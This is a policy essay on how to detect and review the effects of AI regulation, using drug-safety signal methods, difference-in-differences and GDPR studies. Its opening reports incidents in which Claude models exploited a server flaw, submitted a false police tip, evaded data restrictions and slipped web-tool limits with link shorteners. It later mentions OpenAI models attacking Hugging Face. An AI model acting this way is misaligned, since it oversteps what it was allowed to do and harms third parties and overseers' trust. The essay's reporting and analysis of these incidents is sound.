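Even a single event on a specific date can take months to become known. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026, describes four kinds of misbehaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

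Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

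According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered its AI model's false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. A shorter legal reporting deadline would have affected only those nine days, because such deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident.

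The police had the tip in their records the whole time, marked as spam, and never sent it to investigators. SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the case, since nobody was hurt and the published accounts do not suggest that the model deceived the company. Anthropic published the case voluntarily, which is some evidence against the fear that safety reports are becoming less candid, though from only one company.

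The false tip took ten weeks to find, even though it was made on a police website at a known minute. It was not a side effect of a rule, and slow side effects are likely to be harder to find because they leave no such record.

### How drug regulators look for patterns

Drug regulators have worked on detecting slow side effects for decades. A trial typically follows a few thousand patients for a limited time, so rare or delayed side effects often appear only after a drug is on sale. Doctors, patients and manufacturers then report suspected side effects to a central database. One report proves little, since people who take medicines also fall ill for other reasons. Analysts look for combinations of a drug and a symptom that are reported more often than they would expect from the rest of the database.

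Drug safety analysts can compare shares of reports even though they cannot calculate how often a drug causes a symptom. They seldom know how many cases went unreported or exactly how many people took the drug. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of a product's reports that mention a problem, divided by the share of reports about all other products that mention it.

To see how this might work for AI, suppose a regulator has 2,000 reports of problems with AI systems. Of these, 200 are about companion chatbots, which offer users friendship or romance, and 30 of those 200 concern emotional dependence. Of the other 1,800 reports, 40 concern emotional dependence.

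(30 ÷ 200) ÷ (40 ÷ 1,800) = 15% ÷ 2.22% = 6.75

The share of reports that involve dependence is 6.75 times as high for companion chatbots as for the other products. Under a common rule of thumb, analysts treat a result as a signal if this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts differ from what would be expected if the product and the problem were unrelated. It is about 87 here, so the example passes easily.

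A signal is a reason to investigate, not proof that the product caused the problem. For example, lonely people may be more likely both to choose a companion chatbot and to become dependent on any chatbot. The ratio is also calculated only from people who sent a report, so it does not mean that companion chatbot users are 6.75 times as likely to become dependent.

Under-reporting leaves the ratio at 6.75 if people report the same share of cases, such as one in ten, for every product and problem. But suppose 20 of the 30 users dependent on companion chatbots never write in because they do not see their dependence as a problem. The regulator then has 10 reports of dependence out of 180, and the ratio falls to 2.5.

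Publicity can raise the ratio. If a television programme about companion chatbots prompts 30 more people to report dependence, the count rises to 60 out of 230 and the ratio to 11.7, although the chatbots have not changed. Unrelated complaints can lower the ratio. If 400 users of companion chatbots complain about a price rise, the original 30 reports of dependence are now out of 600, and the ratio drops to 2.25.

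This calculation is used to look for harm from a product. To look for harm from a rule, a reviewer would have to compare reports from before and after the rule, or reports about systems the rule covers with reports about systems it doesn't. For example, if a rule made chatbots too cautious about medical questions, complaints about refused help might make up a growing share of reports about the chatbots it covers. The reviewer would still need other methods to establish that the rule caused the increase.

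The incident data that AI laws collect are poorly suited to this calculation, which needs thousands of reports that classify systems and problems in the same way. A California report describes the problem in a short statement, and the law does not require a standard category. Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) found that only two of eight recent EU digital laws require machine-readable reports, and the AI Act is not one of them. Even a perfect database would contain only what somebody noticed and reported. It would miss companies that were never founded and models that developers decided not to publish, so detecting those effects requires other sources.

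### Surveys, panels, data access, audits and whistleblowers

A recurring survey puts the same questions to a similar group of people every year. A regulator could ask developers how long they used their latest model internally before releasing it, or whether a compute threshold affected the model's size. This would cover behaviour that nobody has a reason to report because it breaks no law. But developers know why the regulator is asking and may adjust their answers. The survey also needs to begin before the rule does, to provide a baseline. Regulators still have a year to collect one for many of the EU's high-risk duties.

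A compliance-cost panel follows the same firms over several years and records the hours and money they spend on a rule. It can show whether costs fall as firms learn what to do or remain a burden for the smallest ones. Firms that close drop out of the panel, which makes the rule look cheaper than it was unless someone records why they left. Companies that want a lighter rule have reason to overstate their costs, so researchers should check some of the answers against invoices or payroll records. An American federal agency would also need White House approval to run a panel, a requirement that has delayed retrospective reviews.

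Giving researchers access to data makes regulators less dependent on what companies choose to say. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows approved researchers to request data from the largest ones. Schrepel found that about three quarters of the eight laws require some data on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only of very large platforms. Similar access to records of how people use AI systems could reveal changes that no regulator had thought to ask about. It would also expose private conversations unless the company removed identifying details first, and it would not help regulators count missing start-ups.

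Audits are better at checking whether a company follows a rule than at finding out what the rule does. According to a California Assembly analysis, a July 2025 version of SB 53 would eventually have required annual audits by outside firms to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. A developer that had weakened its protocol to make it easier to follow could still have passed every year. Auditors could detect slow side effects if they also recorded the same few items each time, such as training compute, release dates and scores on an unpublished test. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would be a good place to start.

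Whistleblowers can explain why a number changed, which the other sources rarely do. An employee may know that managers chose a model's size to stay under a threshold, or that lawyers removed a finding from a safety report. But California's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, so someone who plans training runs or edits reports may not qualify. Staying under a threshold is also legal, so an employee may see nothing to report. The state's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports from January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These may provide leads, but a few reports from people who chose to come forward cannot show how common a practice is.

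Most of the six effects are best detected with sources other than incident reports. Counts of companies and published weights would best reveal a loss of small developers or open models, and a panel could help explain it. Unpublished tests are the obvious way to check whether developers are training for the required test. No good public source covers AI use inside companies, so a regulator would have to rely on surveys, audits and the developers' own summaries.

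### Cost and confidentiality

Companies can object that this monitoring would cost too much, and that the people who write reports are often the ones who should be fixing the problem. Arnold and Llerena partly accept this objection. They suggest that companies file a short notice at first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the incident. For less severe events, they suggest regular reports instead of urgent ones, citing the evaluation organisation METR, which argues that periodic reporting saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release. Periodic reporting suits slow effects especially well, because a figure that matters over several years is not needed within 15 days.

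The objection that monitoring costs too much is strongest for small firms, where monitoring could add to the burden it is supposed to measure. A regulator can reduce that cost by surveying only a sample of them. The objection is much weaker for facts that a large developer already has, such as how much compute it used and when its staff first used a model. Release dates, published weights and company registrations are mostly public, so counting them costs developers nothing.

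Confidentiality is a more serious difficulty. Reports may contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses that attackers could use. Anthropic did not name most of the organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems and partly because the organisations had asked not to be named. Companies may also fear that a report will count against them, although the Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

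Arnold and Llerena reply that laws can let companies submit anonymous or combined reports and can set clear limits on who sees the details. They also argue that most of the cost comes from producing the information, so keeping it within a state agency wastes it. That is a good argument for sharing reports among governments, but anonymity works less well for frontier AI than for medicines. Only a handful of companies build the largest models, so readers could often guess which one a detailed summary describes. If the state removes enough detail to prevent that, the summary may no longer show any trend. Giving the full records to a few approved researchers, under a duty of confidence, would avoid some of this loss, but outsiders would have to trust findings they could not check.

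## How to tell whether a rule caused an effect

Suppose a yearly survey shows that AI developers now keep their strongest models in-house for nine months before release, up from four before a new rule. The rule may have caused the longer delay, but the companies may have had other reasons for it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a treatment effect as the difference between a unit's outcome with a treatment and its outcome without it. Reviewers of a rule can't observe what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), so they have to estimate that from something they can observe, such as the same developers before the rule took effect or similar developers it doesn't cover.

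### Ways to estimate the counterfactual

The simplest method is to compare the same firms before and after the rule. This requires baseline data, and the measured difference includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. The order applied to everyone from the same date, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of any other company-wide change. But the programmers had started using AI tools in different months, so the researchers could estimate the effect of the tools.

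A regulator can create the same kind of variation by introducing a rule in phases. If the rule reaches some firms a year before others, the later firms show roughly what would have happened without it. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* (2024) of a meeting on retrospective review, the EPA used regional rules this way to evaluate its petrol standards.

The EU AI Act also takes effect in stages, but mostly by duty, so each new duty applies to all the firms concerned on the same date. The high-risk duties are a partial exception, because those for systems built into products start eight months later than many of the others. Comparing the two groups during those months would be a poor test of the duties' effect, because makers of medical devices differ from makers of hiring software and will be preparing for their own deadline.

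Reviewers can also compare firms that the rule covers with firms that it doesn't, but the two groups often differ before the rule takes effect. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, describes a study of sewage plants that received subsidised loans to reduce their pollution. The plants with loans improved, but they had already been cleaner than the plants that applied and didn't get loans. Comparing the two groups only after the loans would have overstated the program's effect.

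If a rule applies above some threshold, reviewers can compare firms just above it with firms just below. The two groups should be similar, so a sudden difference at the threshold is probably due to the rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes this method for India's data protection act, which places extra duties on firms that the government classes as significant. The method fails if firms can choose their side of the threshold. For example, AI developers who shrink their models to stay under a compute threshold can't be fairly compared with those above it.

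### A worked example

Difference-in-differences combines the before-and-after comparison with the comparison between groups. In this invented example, a safety rule covers some firms that deploy AI systems, and a regulator counts incidents at both covered and uncovered firms.

| Incidents per 100 deployments | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | 12 | 9 | −3 |
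| Other firms | 11 | 10 | −1 |

(9 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −3 − (−1) = −2

The estimated effect is two fewer incidents per 100 deployments. Looking only at the covered firms would give three fewer, and looking only at the later period would give one fewer.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, which here means that the covered firms' rate would also have fallen by one without the rule. Nobody can test this directly, but reviewers can check whether the two groups' rates changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If the covered firms' rate was already falling by three a year while the others' fell by one, the rule may have had no effect.

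The rule must also not affect the other firms. If they copy the covered firms' new safety practices, part of their improvement is due to the rule, and the estimate of two is too small. If risky customers move to them, their rate goes up and the estimate is too large. Morgenstern warns that this can happen whenever both groups compete in the same market, and suggests comparing against plants from unrelated industries.

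The two groups also have to count incidents the same way. A rule that requires covered firms to report incidents may raise their recorded rate while making them safer.

Randall Lutter used difference-in-differences to study an American rule that required egg farmers to control a type of salmonella found almost only in eggs. Using the national database of food poisoning, he compared illness from that type with illness from other types, which are common in poultry but not in eggs. The government had forecast a benefit, but Lutter could not reject the hypothesis that the rule had no effect. This is weaker than showing that it had none.

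American state laws on AI in election campaigns have allowed a similar study. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software on the websites, emails and social media posts of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025. In their first model, which only partly adjusted for lasting differences between states, candidates in states that prohibit deceptive AI content used about 15 percent more AI content than those in states with no such law.

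States may have passed these laws because AI campaigning was already common there, so the higher use of AI content in those states does not show that the laws backfired. A second model compared candidates in the same state before and after its law, and allowed for changes in other states in the same year. It estimated an overall effect close to zero, with a range of uncertainty that included both a small rise and a small fall. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI content under a state law, but Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that this does not show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. The laws mostly target deceptive content, but the software looked for AI content of any kind, so a law that ended all deception might barely change the total.

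### Why frontier AI is hard to study

Thousands of candidates ran under those state laws, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Suppose a rule covers one firm out of ten, and that firm's incident rate falls more than any other's. A permutation test calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the rule had no effect and the covered firm had been picked at random. One of the ten firms must have the largest fall, so the covered firm would have it by chance one time in ten. The p-value therefore can't go below 0.1, however large the fall, and researchers usually require 0.05 or less.

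With two covered firms, there are 45 possible pairs, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/45, or about 0.02. But the test treats the choice of firms as random, and frontier laws deliberately cover the largest developers, which may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their incident rates.

Catastrophes are rare, so a period without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose regulators have watched 20 models for three years each, or 60 model-years, without a catastrophe. If the risk were 5 percent per model per year, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record is therefore consistent with a risk of up to about 5 percent per model per year. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of observations: 3 ÷ 60 = 5%.

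Bringing that limit down to 1 percent would take 300 model-years without a catastrophe. This is optimistic because the calculation treats each model-year as independent, while models from one developer often share training data and safety methods. If there were also no catastrophes before the rule, there is no change in their number to attribute to it.

Reviewers can count less serious incidents and near misses, which are common enough to compare. They must then assume that a rule that reduces small incidents also reduces the risk of large ones. That is uncertain for AI, because a filter that stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice may do nothing about a model that deceives its developer.

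Firms often comply before they have to. Morgenstern reports that regulators sometimes relied on outdated information about firms' existing practices. In at least one case, the EPA missed pollution cuts that firms had already made under state rules or voluntary programs. Such mistakes led regulators to overestimate both the costs and the benefits of new rules. Early compliance also distorts the baseline for measuring a rule's effects. The Commission proposed the AI Act more than six years before many high-risk duties start, so a survey of firms in 2027 would find some that have already adapted. The survey would still be worth doing, but using it as a baseline would make the Act's effects look smaller than they were.

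The technology also changes during the study, so a review might begin with one generation of models and end with another that is more capable and has different faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the same difficulty in India, where the data protection act takes effect while firms are adopting generative AI. It recommends comparing these firms with others that use the technology but aren't subject to such regulation. This is feasible for ordinary businesses but much harder for frontier developers, who tend to sell the same model everywhere and may follow the strictest law in all their markets.

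Early research on the AI Act is still far from showing what effects the Act has had. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than four million description pages on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, along with discussions and records of changes, up to about a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. They found just over 1,500 entries that referred to the Act, mostly statements about who was responsible for compliance. These entries help describe how developers talk about the law. But there is no baseline, because nobody mentioned the Act before it existed, and the search would miss any developer who changed a model because of the Act without writing about it.

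### Forecasts compared with results

Regulators can also learn from how accurate earlier forecasts were. Morgenstern summarises nine case studies of American environmental rules, which together compare 34 forecasts with later estimates of what happened. A forecast counts as accurate if it was within about 25 percent of the later estimate.

| | Overestimated | Underestimated | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
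| Costs | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Benefits or effectiveness | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Overall, the forecasts show a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, but this result depends heavily on a few studies. Nine of the ten overestimates of cost come from two studies, one of five kinds of household appliance and the other of the sewage-plant loans in four states. The appliance study also supplies five of the six underestimates of benefits, and it counted any technical progress that the forecasts had missed as an effect of the rules. Without that study, there are ten overestimates of benefits and one underestimate.

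Case selection is another problem. The project first planned to study whole classes of rules, which would have kept researchers from picking the interesting ones, but the data were not good enough. It instead chose most of the cases from competing proposals, partly for their originality and scientific merit. The results therefore describe rules that researchers were able and eager to study. Morgenstern accepts that they don't support statistical conclusions about rules in general, and recommends drawing future cases at random from all major rules.

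The individual studies are more informative than the totals. A rule on paper mills cut chloroform emissions almost exactly as forecast, but it cut other organic pollutants by only about half the forecast amount and had no significant effect on fine particles. Reviewers who measured only chloroform would have judged the rule a complete success.

Forecasts of technology were sometimes too pessimistic and sometimes too optimistic. Appliances turned out cheaper and more efficient than expected. Biofuels developed more slowly than expected, and the price of the credits that fuel companies needed under the renewable fuel standard exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 percent in 2013 and again in 2014. Legislators regulating AI have to make similar forecasts about a technology that changes faster than appliances or biofuels.

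### What the GDPR did to apps

The best-studied digital rule is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations use personal data. Legislators passed it in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019.

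Until the autumn of 2017, about 100,000 apps left the store each quarter. Around the time the law took effect, the number rose to 600,000, and within a year the store had lost about a third of its apps. The apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of usage. The number of new apps arriving fell by 47 percent. Janßen and colleagues consider this the greater loss, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. They estimate that having fewer new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

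Apps exited in a burst when the law took effect, but the number of new apps began to fall earlier because developers expected the law. The loss to consumers would build up over years as fewer new apps replaced old ones, and users would not complain about apps that had never been created.

The study's weak point is that it can't establish how many apps would have left the store without the law. Janßen and colleagues compared developers in the EU with developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of the EU developers' apps left the store, while in the other countries the figure ranged from 38 to 50 percent. The law applies to anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, so it may have driven out apps all over the world. But something unrelated to the law could also have driven them out, and the researchers acknowledge that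 they had no control group.

Critics suggest that the number of apps fell because Google was clearing its store of outdated and low-quality apps at the time. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard. The number began to fall about eight weeks before the law took effect. Apple's store, which was subject to the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following months and had already been shrinking.

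Janßen and colleagues argued that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the burst of exits, but the critics say the team overlooked the December announcement. Janßen and colleagues also point out that apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter. The GDPR could explain this, but so could Google's clean-up, which targeted apps that mishandled personal data.

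The evidence on new apps is better. Their number roughly halved in Apple's store too, where Google's clean-up can't have been the cause. The drop could still partly reflect a maturing market, since both stores had been open for about ten years. The GDPR probably discouraged some new apps, but how much of the 47 percent drop it caused is unknown.

### What the GDPR did to web technology

Most websites rely on outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising, count visitors and show videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites from a French internet address and record each site's vendors. They did this just before the GDPR took effect and 13 more times in 2018.

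One week after the privacy law took effect, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by about 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. About three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline. Sites mostly kept the largest vendors. Those that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one of them, kept Google's 99 percent of the time. Market concentration, measured by the sum of the squares of vendors' market shares, rose by 17 percent, so the law had, at least briefly, strengthened the companies that collect the most data.

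By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to about their starting levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6 percent fewer vendors and concentration was still 6 percent higher. A review after one week would have reported a serious side effect, but most of it had disappeared after seven months.

Neither date fully shows the law's effect, because the level before the law is not what vendor use would have been without it. Vendor use had been growing by about 6 percent a year. If that had continued, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by December, compared with the 14.6 that the researchers estimated, so part of the fall may have lasted. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the recovery may reflect how websites respond to an unenforced law.

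Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid control group, since many websites outside the EU also changed how they treated visitors. They also had only one measurement from before the law, so their data could not show the earlier trend. They place most confidence in the one-week figure because little else could have changed in so short a time. This is a good reason to believe that the GDPR caused the sudden fall, but the method works only for fast effects, because more possible causes arise with each additional month.

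More measurements before the GDPR took effect would have helped a lot. Legislators had passed it two years earlier, and the software needed only a list of websites, so regulators could have run it every month during that time.

### What an AI rule should specify at adoption

Aldy, who found no plans for later analysis in recent major American rules, recommends that agencies publish the evaluation method with the rule, and that specialists in research design help write it. Morgenstern lists what the plan should specify: measurable outcomes, a comparison group, the data needed, the smallest adequate sample, and the period of the evaluation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* shows that an evaluation can be planned before a law takes effect, by matching each of seven questions about India's act with a method.

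For an AI rule, the plan should name possible side effects as well as the intended benefit, and specify which direction of change would be a warning. The baseline should start when legislators propose the rule, or earlier if records exist. Somebody should keep a dated list of other events that could affect the outcome, such as new model releases, changes in app-store policy and laws in other countries. The plan should also set at least two review dates, one soon after the rule takes effect and one several years later, because effects can fade, as they did among web vendors, or build up, as they may have among apps.

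Calculating the required sample size in advance shows whether a study is worth attempting. In the invented example above, the rule prevented two incidents per 100 deployments. If each group had only 100 deployments in each period and incidents occurred independently, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 15 fewer incidents to 11 more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction of two per 100, the regulator would need about 8,200 deployments in each group, both before and after the rule. That may be realistic for hiring software but isn't for frontier models.

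Regulators could learn more by choosing at random which firms a rule applies to first, but this would leave some people without protection for longer. Morgenstern observes great reluctance to treat groups differently in environmental protection, and the objection is at least as strong for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe. The objection is much weaker for the details of a rule, such as how often firms must report. A regulator could assign some firms to report every quarter and others once a year, then compare the costs and the number of problems each group found.

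For frontier models, the plan should state that no statistical test is likely to show whether the rule prevents catastrophes. It should also name the evidence reviewers will use instead, such as near misses, the results of unpublished tests and detailed investigations of individual cases. Otherwise, a later review could mistake a finding of "no significant effect" for proof that the rule had failed, or years without a catastrophe for proof that it had worked.

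## When a review starts, who conducts it and who can change the rule

Even a well-designed evaluation needs a trigger, whether a date, an event such as a serious incident, or a measured threshold.

### Dates, events and thresholds

A fixed date triggers a review even when nobody has noticed a problem, which makes it useful for effects that emerge slowly. Article 112 of the EU AI Act, for instance, sets a timetable of reviews. But a date chosen years ahead may fall long after the rule has gone wrong, or before there is anything to measure. Drafters also have to say whether the review must start or finish by that date. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, mentions that a section 610 review of an EPA rule on wastewater from waste-treatment companies lasted ten years and changed nothing.

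An event brings public attention and political support that a date rarely does. Ahern (2025) writes in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* that before 2017, regulators around the world thought distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, were too immature to regulate in finance. They began to reconsider when companies rushed to raise money by issuing digital coins. The collapse of the trading platform FTX in late 2022 then convinced many of them that they could not leave the sector unregulated. By then, FTX's founder had already committed the fraud for which he was later convicted.

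Whether an event triggers a review also depends on how the law defines the event. If a law required a review after every "critical safety incident" as California defines it, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would arguably not have triggered one. An effect that emerges slowly would never trigger one. Reviewers who start from an accident will probably ask whether a stricter rule would have prevented it, and they may never consider the rule's side effects.

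Legislators can account for gradual change by requiring a review when a measurement crosses a threshold, for example if the share of new AI models with published weights falls by a third from its level before the rule. But someone has to take the measurement every year, and legislators have to choose the threshold before they know how much the measurement normally varies. Suppose a regulator watches 20 indicators, and each has a 5 percent chance of crossing its threshold in a given year through random variation alone. If they vary independently, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, so the regulator would start a needless review in most years. Requiring the same indicator to cross its threshold two years in a row cuts that chance to about 5 percent, but delays every justified review by a year.

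A law can combine the triggers by setting a latest start date for the review and letting an event or a threshold bring it forward.

### Five-yearly reviews of American air standards

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits on six common pollutants and to review each limit every five years, with advice from an independent committee of scientists. The agency may keep a limit or revise it. Congress wanted the limits to follow the best available information, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw Podcast*.

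The agency "rarely, if ever" meets this timetable, according to E&E News' *Pruitt outlines plan to overhaul Clean Air Act reviews*. Pruitt (2018), writing as head of the EPA, admitted that the agency was "routinely taking twice that time". Five of the six reviews were overdue in April 2026, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). The last column of the table shows the date five years after the latest review.

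| Pollutant | Latest review | Result | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | Kept the 1971 limit | 2016 |
| Lead | 2016 | Kept the 2008 limit | 2021 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | Kept the 2010 limit | 2023 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | Kept the 2010 limit | 2024 |
| Ozone | 2020 | Kept the 2015 limit | 2025 |

All five reviews left the limit unchanged, which fits GAO's finding that mandatory reviews usually lead to no changes. Each decision may have been right, but the EPA has reviewed the carbon monoxide limit only three times since 1971, so nobody was formally checking it for most of that period.

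The statutory duty lets members of the public sue the EPA to force a review when it misses a deadline, and environmental groups have often done so. But in April 2026, Jenner & Block found no pending suit over any of the five late reviews. According to the firm, environmental groups had not sued because they expected to dislike what the Trump administration would decide.

One of the late reviews, on nitrogen oxides, already had a deadline from an earlier suit. In 2024 the Biden administration agreed with environmental groups to finish it by the end of 2028. In July 2026 the same groups agreed to move the decision to 2029, when President Trump will have left office. A lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity said "we didn't think this administration was going to do anything responsible" with the limit (Guillén, 2026, *Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump's successor*).

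A duty to review that is enforced only by lawsuits works only while someone who can afford to sue expects to like the review's result. With AI rules, developers who want lighter duties and campaigners who want stricter ones could each let a missed deadline go unchallenged under a government they distrust. An expiry date takes effect without a lawsuit, which is one reason legislators use it to force a decision.

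Deadlines can also rush the science. The EPA's scientific advisers complained in 2006 that the agency was "perpetually caught in a bind" of rushing to meet court-ordered deadlines. In 2018 Pruitt ordered staff to begin the next ozone review in time to meet its five-year deadline of October 2020, and told them to consider merging some of the assessments. He also wanted the particle review, which was already under way, finished by December 2020. The agency completed both reviews that December, but Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* notes that it had also disbanded a specialist panel that traditionally advised its staff. Both decisions kept the existing limits. In August 2023 the EPA announced a new ozone review, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, and in 2024 it tightened the limit on fine particles. Haste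 may have weakened the ozone decision, but the change of president could equally explain both the new review and the tighter particle limit.

Even an air-quality review done on time reveals little about the effects of the existing limit, because it mainly considers whether the limit still protects health in light of current science. Lutter found that when the EPA revised its particle standards in 2006, it did not assess the costs and benefits of meeting the old standard, even though many areas had still not met it. The Clean Air Act requires the scientific advisers to report on harmful social, economic and energy effects of the ways states might meet a limit, but GAO found in 2015 that they had never done so because the EPA had never asked. Pruitt's memorandum added the question to a standard list. An AI law could avoid the same gap by naming the side effects that reviewers must examine.

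A fixed cycle can also give opponents an argument against revising a rule early. In February 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, little more than three years after deciding to keep it at 12. A federal appeals court upheld the change, and in August 2026 business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026), they argue that the EPA may not revise a limit outside the five-year cycle without first completing a thorough scientific review. The Chamber represents companies that the limit burdens. The drafters of an AI law could prevent a similar dispute by stating that the review date is the latest date for a revision and specifying how much evidence an earlier one needs.

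### How often to review

A simple model shows what the best interval depends on. It is an illustration and does not estimate the costs of any real rule.

Suppose each review costs C and brings the rule fully up to date. The rule then falls behind the technology, and t years after a review it costs the public kt a year in missed dangers and needless burdens. If reviews are T years apart, these costs add up to kT²/2 between reviews, an average of kT/2 a year. The review itself adds C/T a year.

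Average yearly cost = kT/2 + C/T

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, k/2 − C/T², equals zero, which gives:

T = √(2C/k)

With C = 2 and k = 1, the best interval is √4, or two years. If the rule falls behind 16 times as fast (k = 16), the best interval is √(4/16), or six months. The table gives the average yearly cost of three intervals when C = 2.

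| Interval between reviews | Slow change (k = 1) | Fast change (k = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4.25 | 8 |
| Two years | 2 | 17 |
| Five years | 2.9 | 40.4 |

Because of the square root, a rule that goes out of date 16 times as fast needs reviews only four times as often. Waiting too long is a fairly small mistake when change is slow. A five-year interval then costs 45 percent more than the best interval, compared with about five times as much when change is fast.

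Some measures of AI have changed very fast. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that frontier models scored under 1 percent at launch. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A rule adopted in March 2026 with a review every two years would not have its first review until March 2028.

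A test score does not give a value for k, however, because k measures the harm an outdated rule does. A threshold based on training compute may become outdated quickly, while a rule that protects whistleblowers may stay relevant much longer, so different parts of the same law can need different intervals.

The model's most serious omission is the lack of evidence at early reviews. It assumes every review is equally informative, but six months after a rule takes effect there may be too few incidents to compare, and temporary effects can look permanent, as the GDPR's effect on web vendors would have at first. Frequent reviews could lead a regulator to change a rule in response to a temporary effect and change it back six months later. Firms would pay to adapt each time, and the model omits that cost too. Ahern favours agile regulation but accepts that quick policy changes are rare in complex,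 young fields, and thinks they should be rare.

The model also assumes that a review fixes the rule at once. If a change takes d years to come into force, the rule is always d years further behind, however often it is reviewed, and the average yearly cost rises by kd. EU legislators took about eight months to amend the AI Act in 2026. With k = 16, a delay that long adds about 10.7 to the yearly cost, more than the total of 8 at the best review interval with no delay.

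Splitting the review in two would help with the shortage of evidence. Every six months, a small team could check whether a definition or compute threshold still fits the technology, which doesn't require estimating the rule's effects. The full evaluation could wait until there is enough data to estimate them.

### Who conducts the review

American governments have almost always had the agency that issued a rule review it. Wiener and Bennear (2019), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, argue that this may be partly why reviews have achieved so little. The agency usually has the most data and expertise, and the legal power to revise the rule. But a review takes staff away from other work, and it is awkward for an agency to criticise its own past decisions.

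Wiener and Bennear recommend choosing a reviewer whose abilities and incentives suit the purpose of the review. An agency that examines one rule at a time can find ways to make that rule cheaper, but it cannot easily see the combined effect of several agencies' rules on one industry or discover that regulators everywhere make the same forecasting mistake. The table applies their approach to five possible reviewers. The entries below the first row are partly inference.

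| Reviewer | Expertise | Incentive | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency that issued the rule | Knows the rule best | Reluctant to criticise itself | Best |
| A separate office in the agency | Trained in evaluation | No stake in the rule, but the same leaders | Nearly as good |
| A central oversight body | Broad, with less detail | Follows the government's priorities | Relies on agencies |
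| A legislative office | Broad, and can hire specialists | Independent of the agency, but not of the legislature | Needs legal powers |
| Outside researchers | Often strong on methods | Choose questions that interest them or their funders | Weakest |

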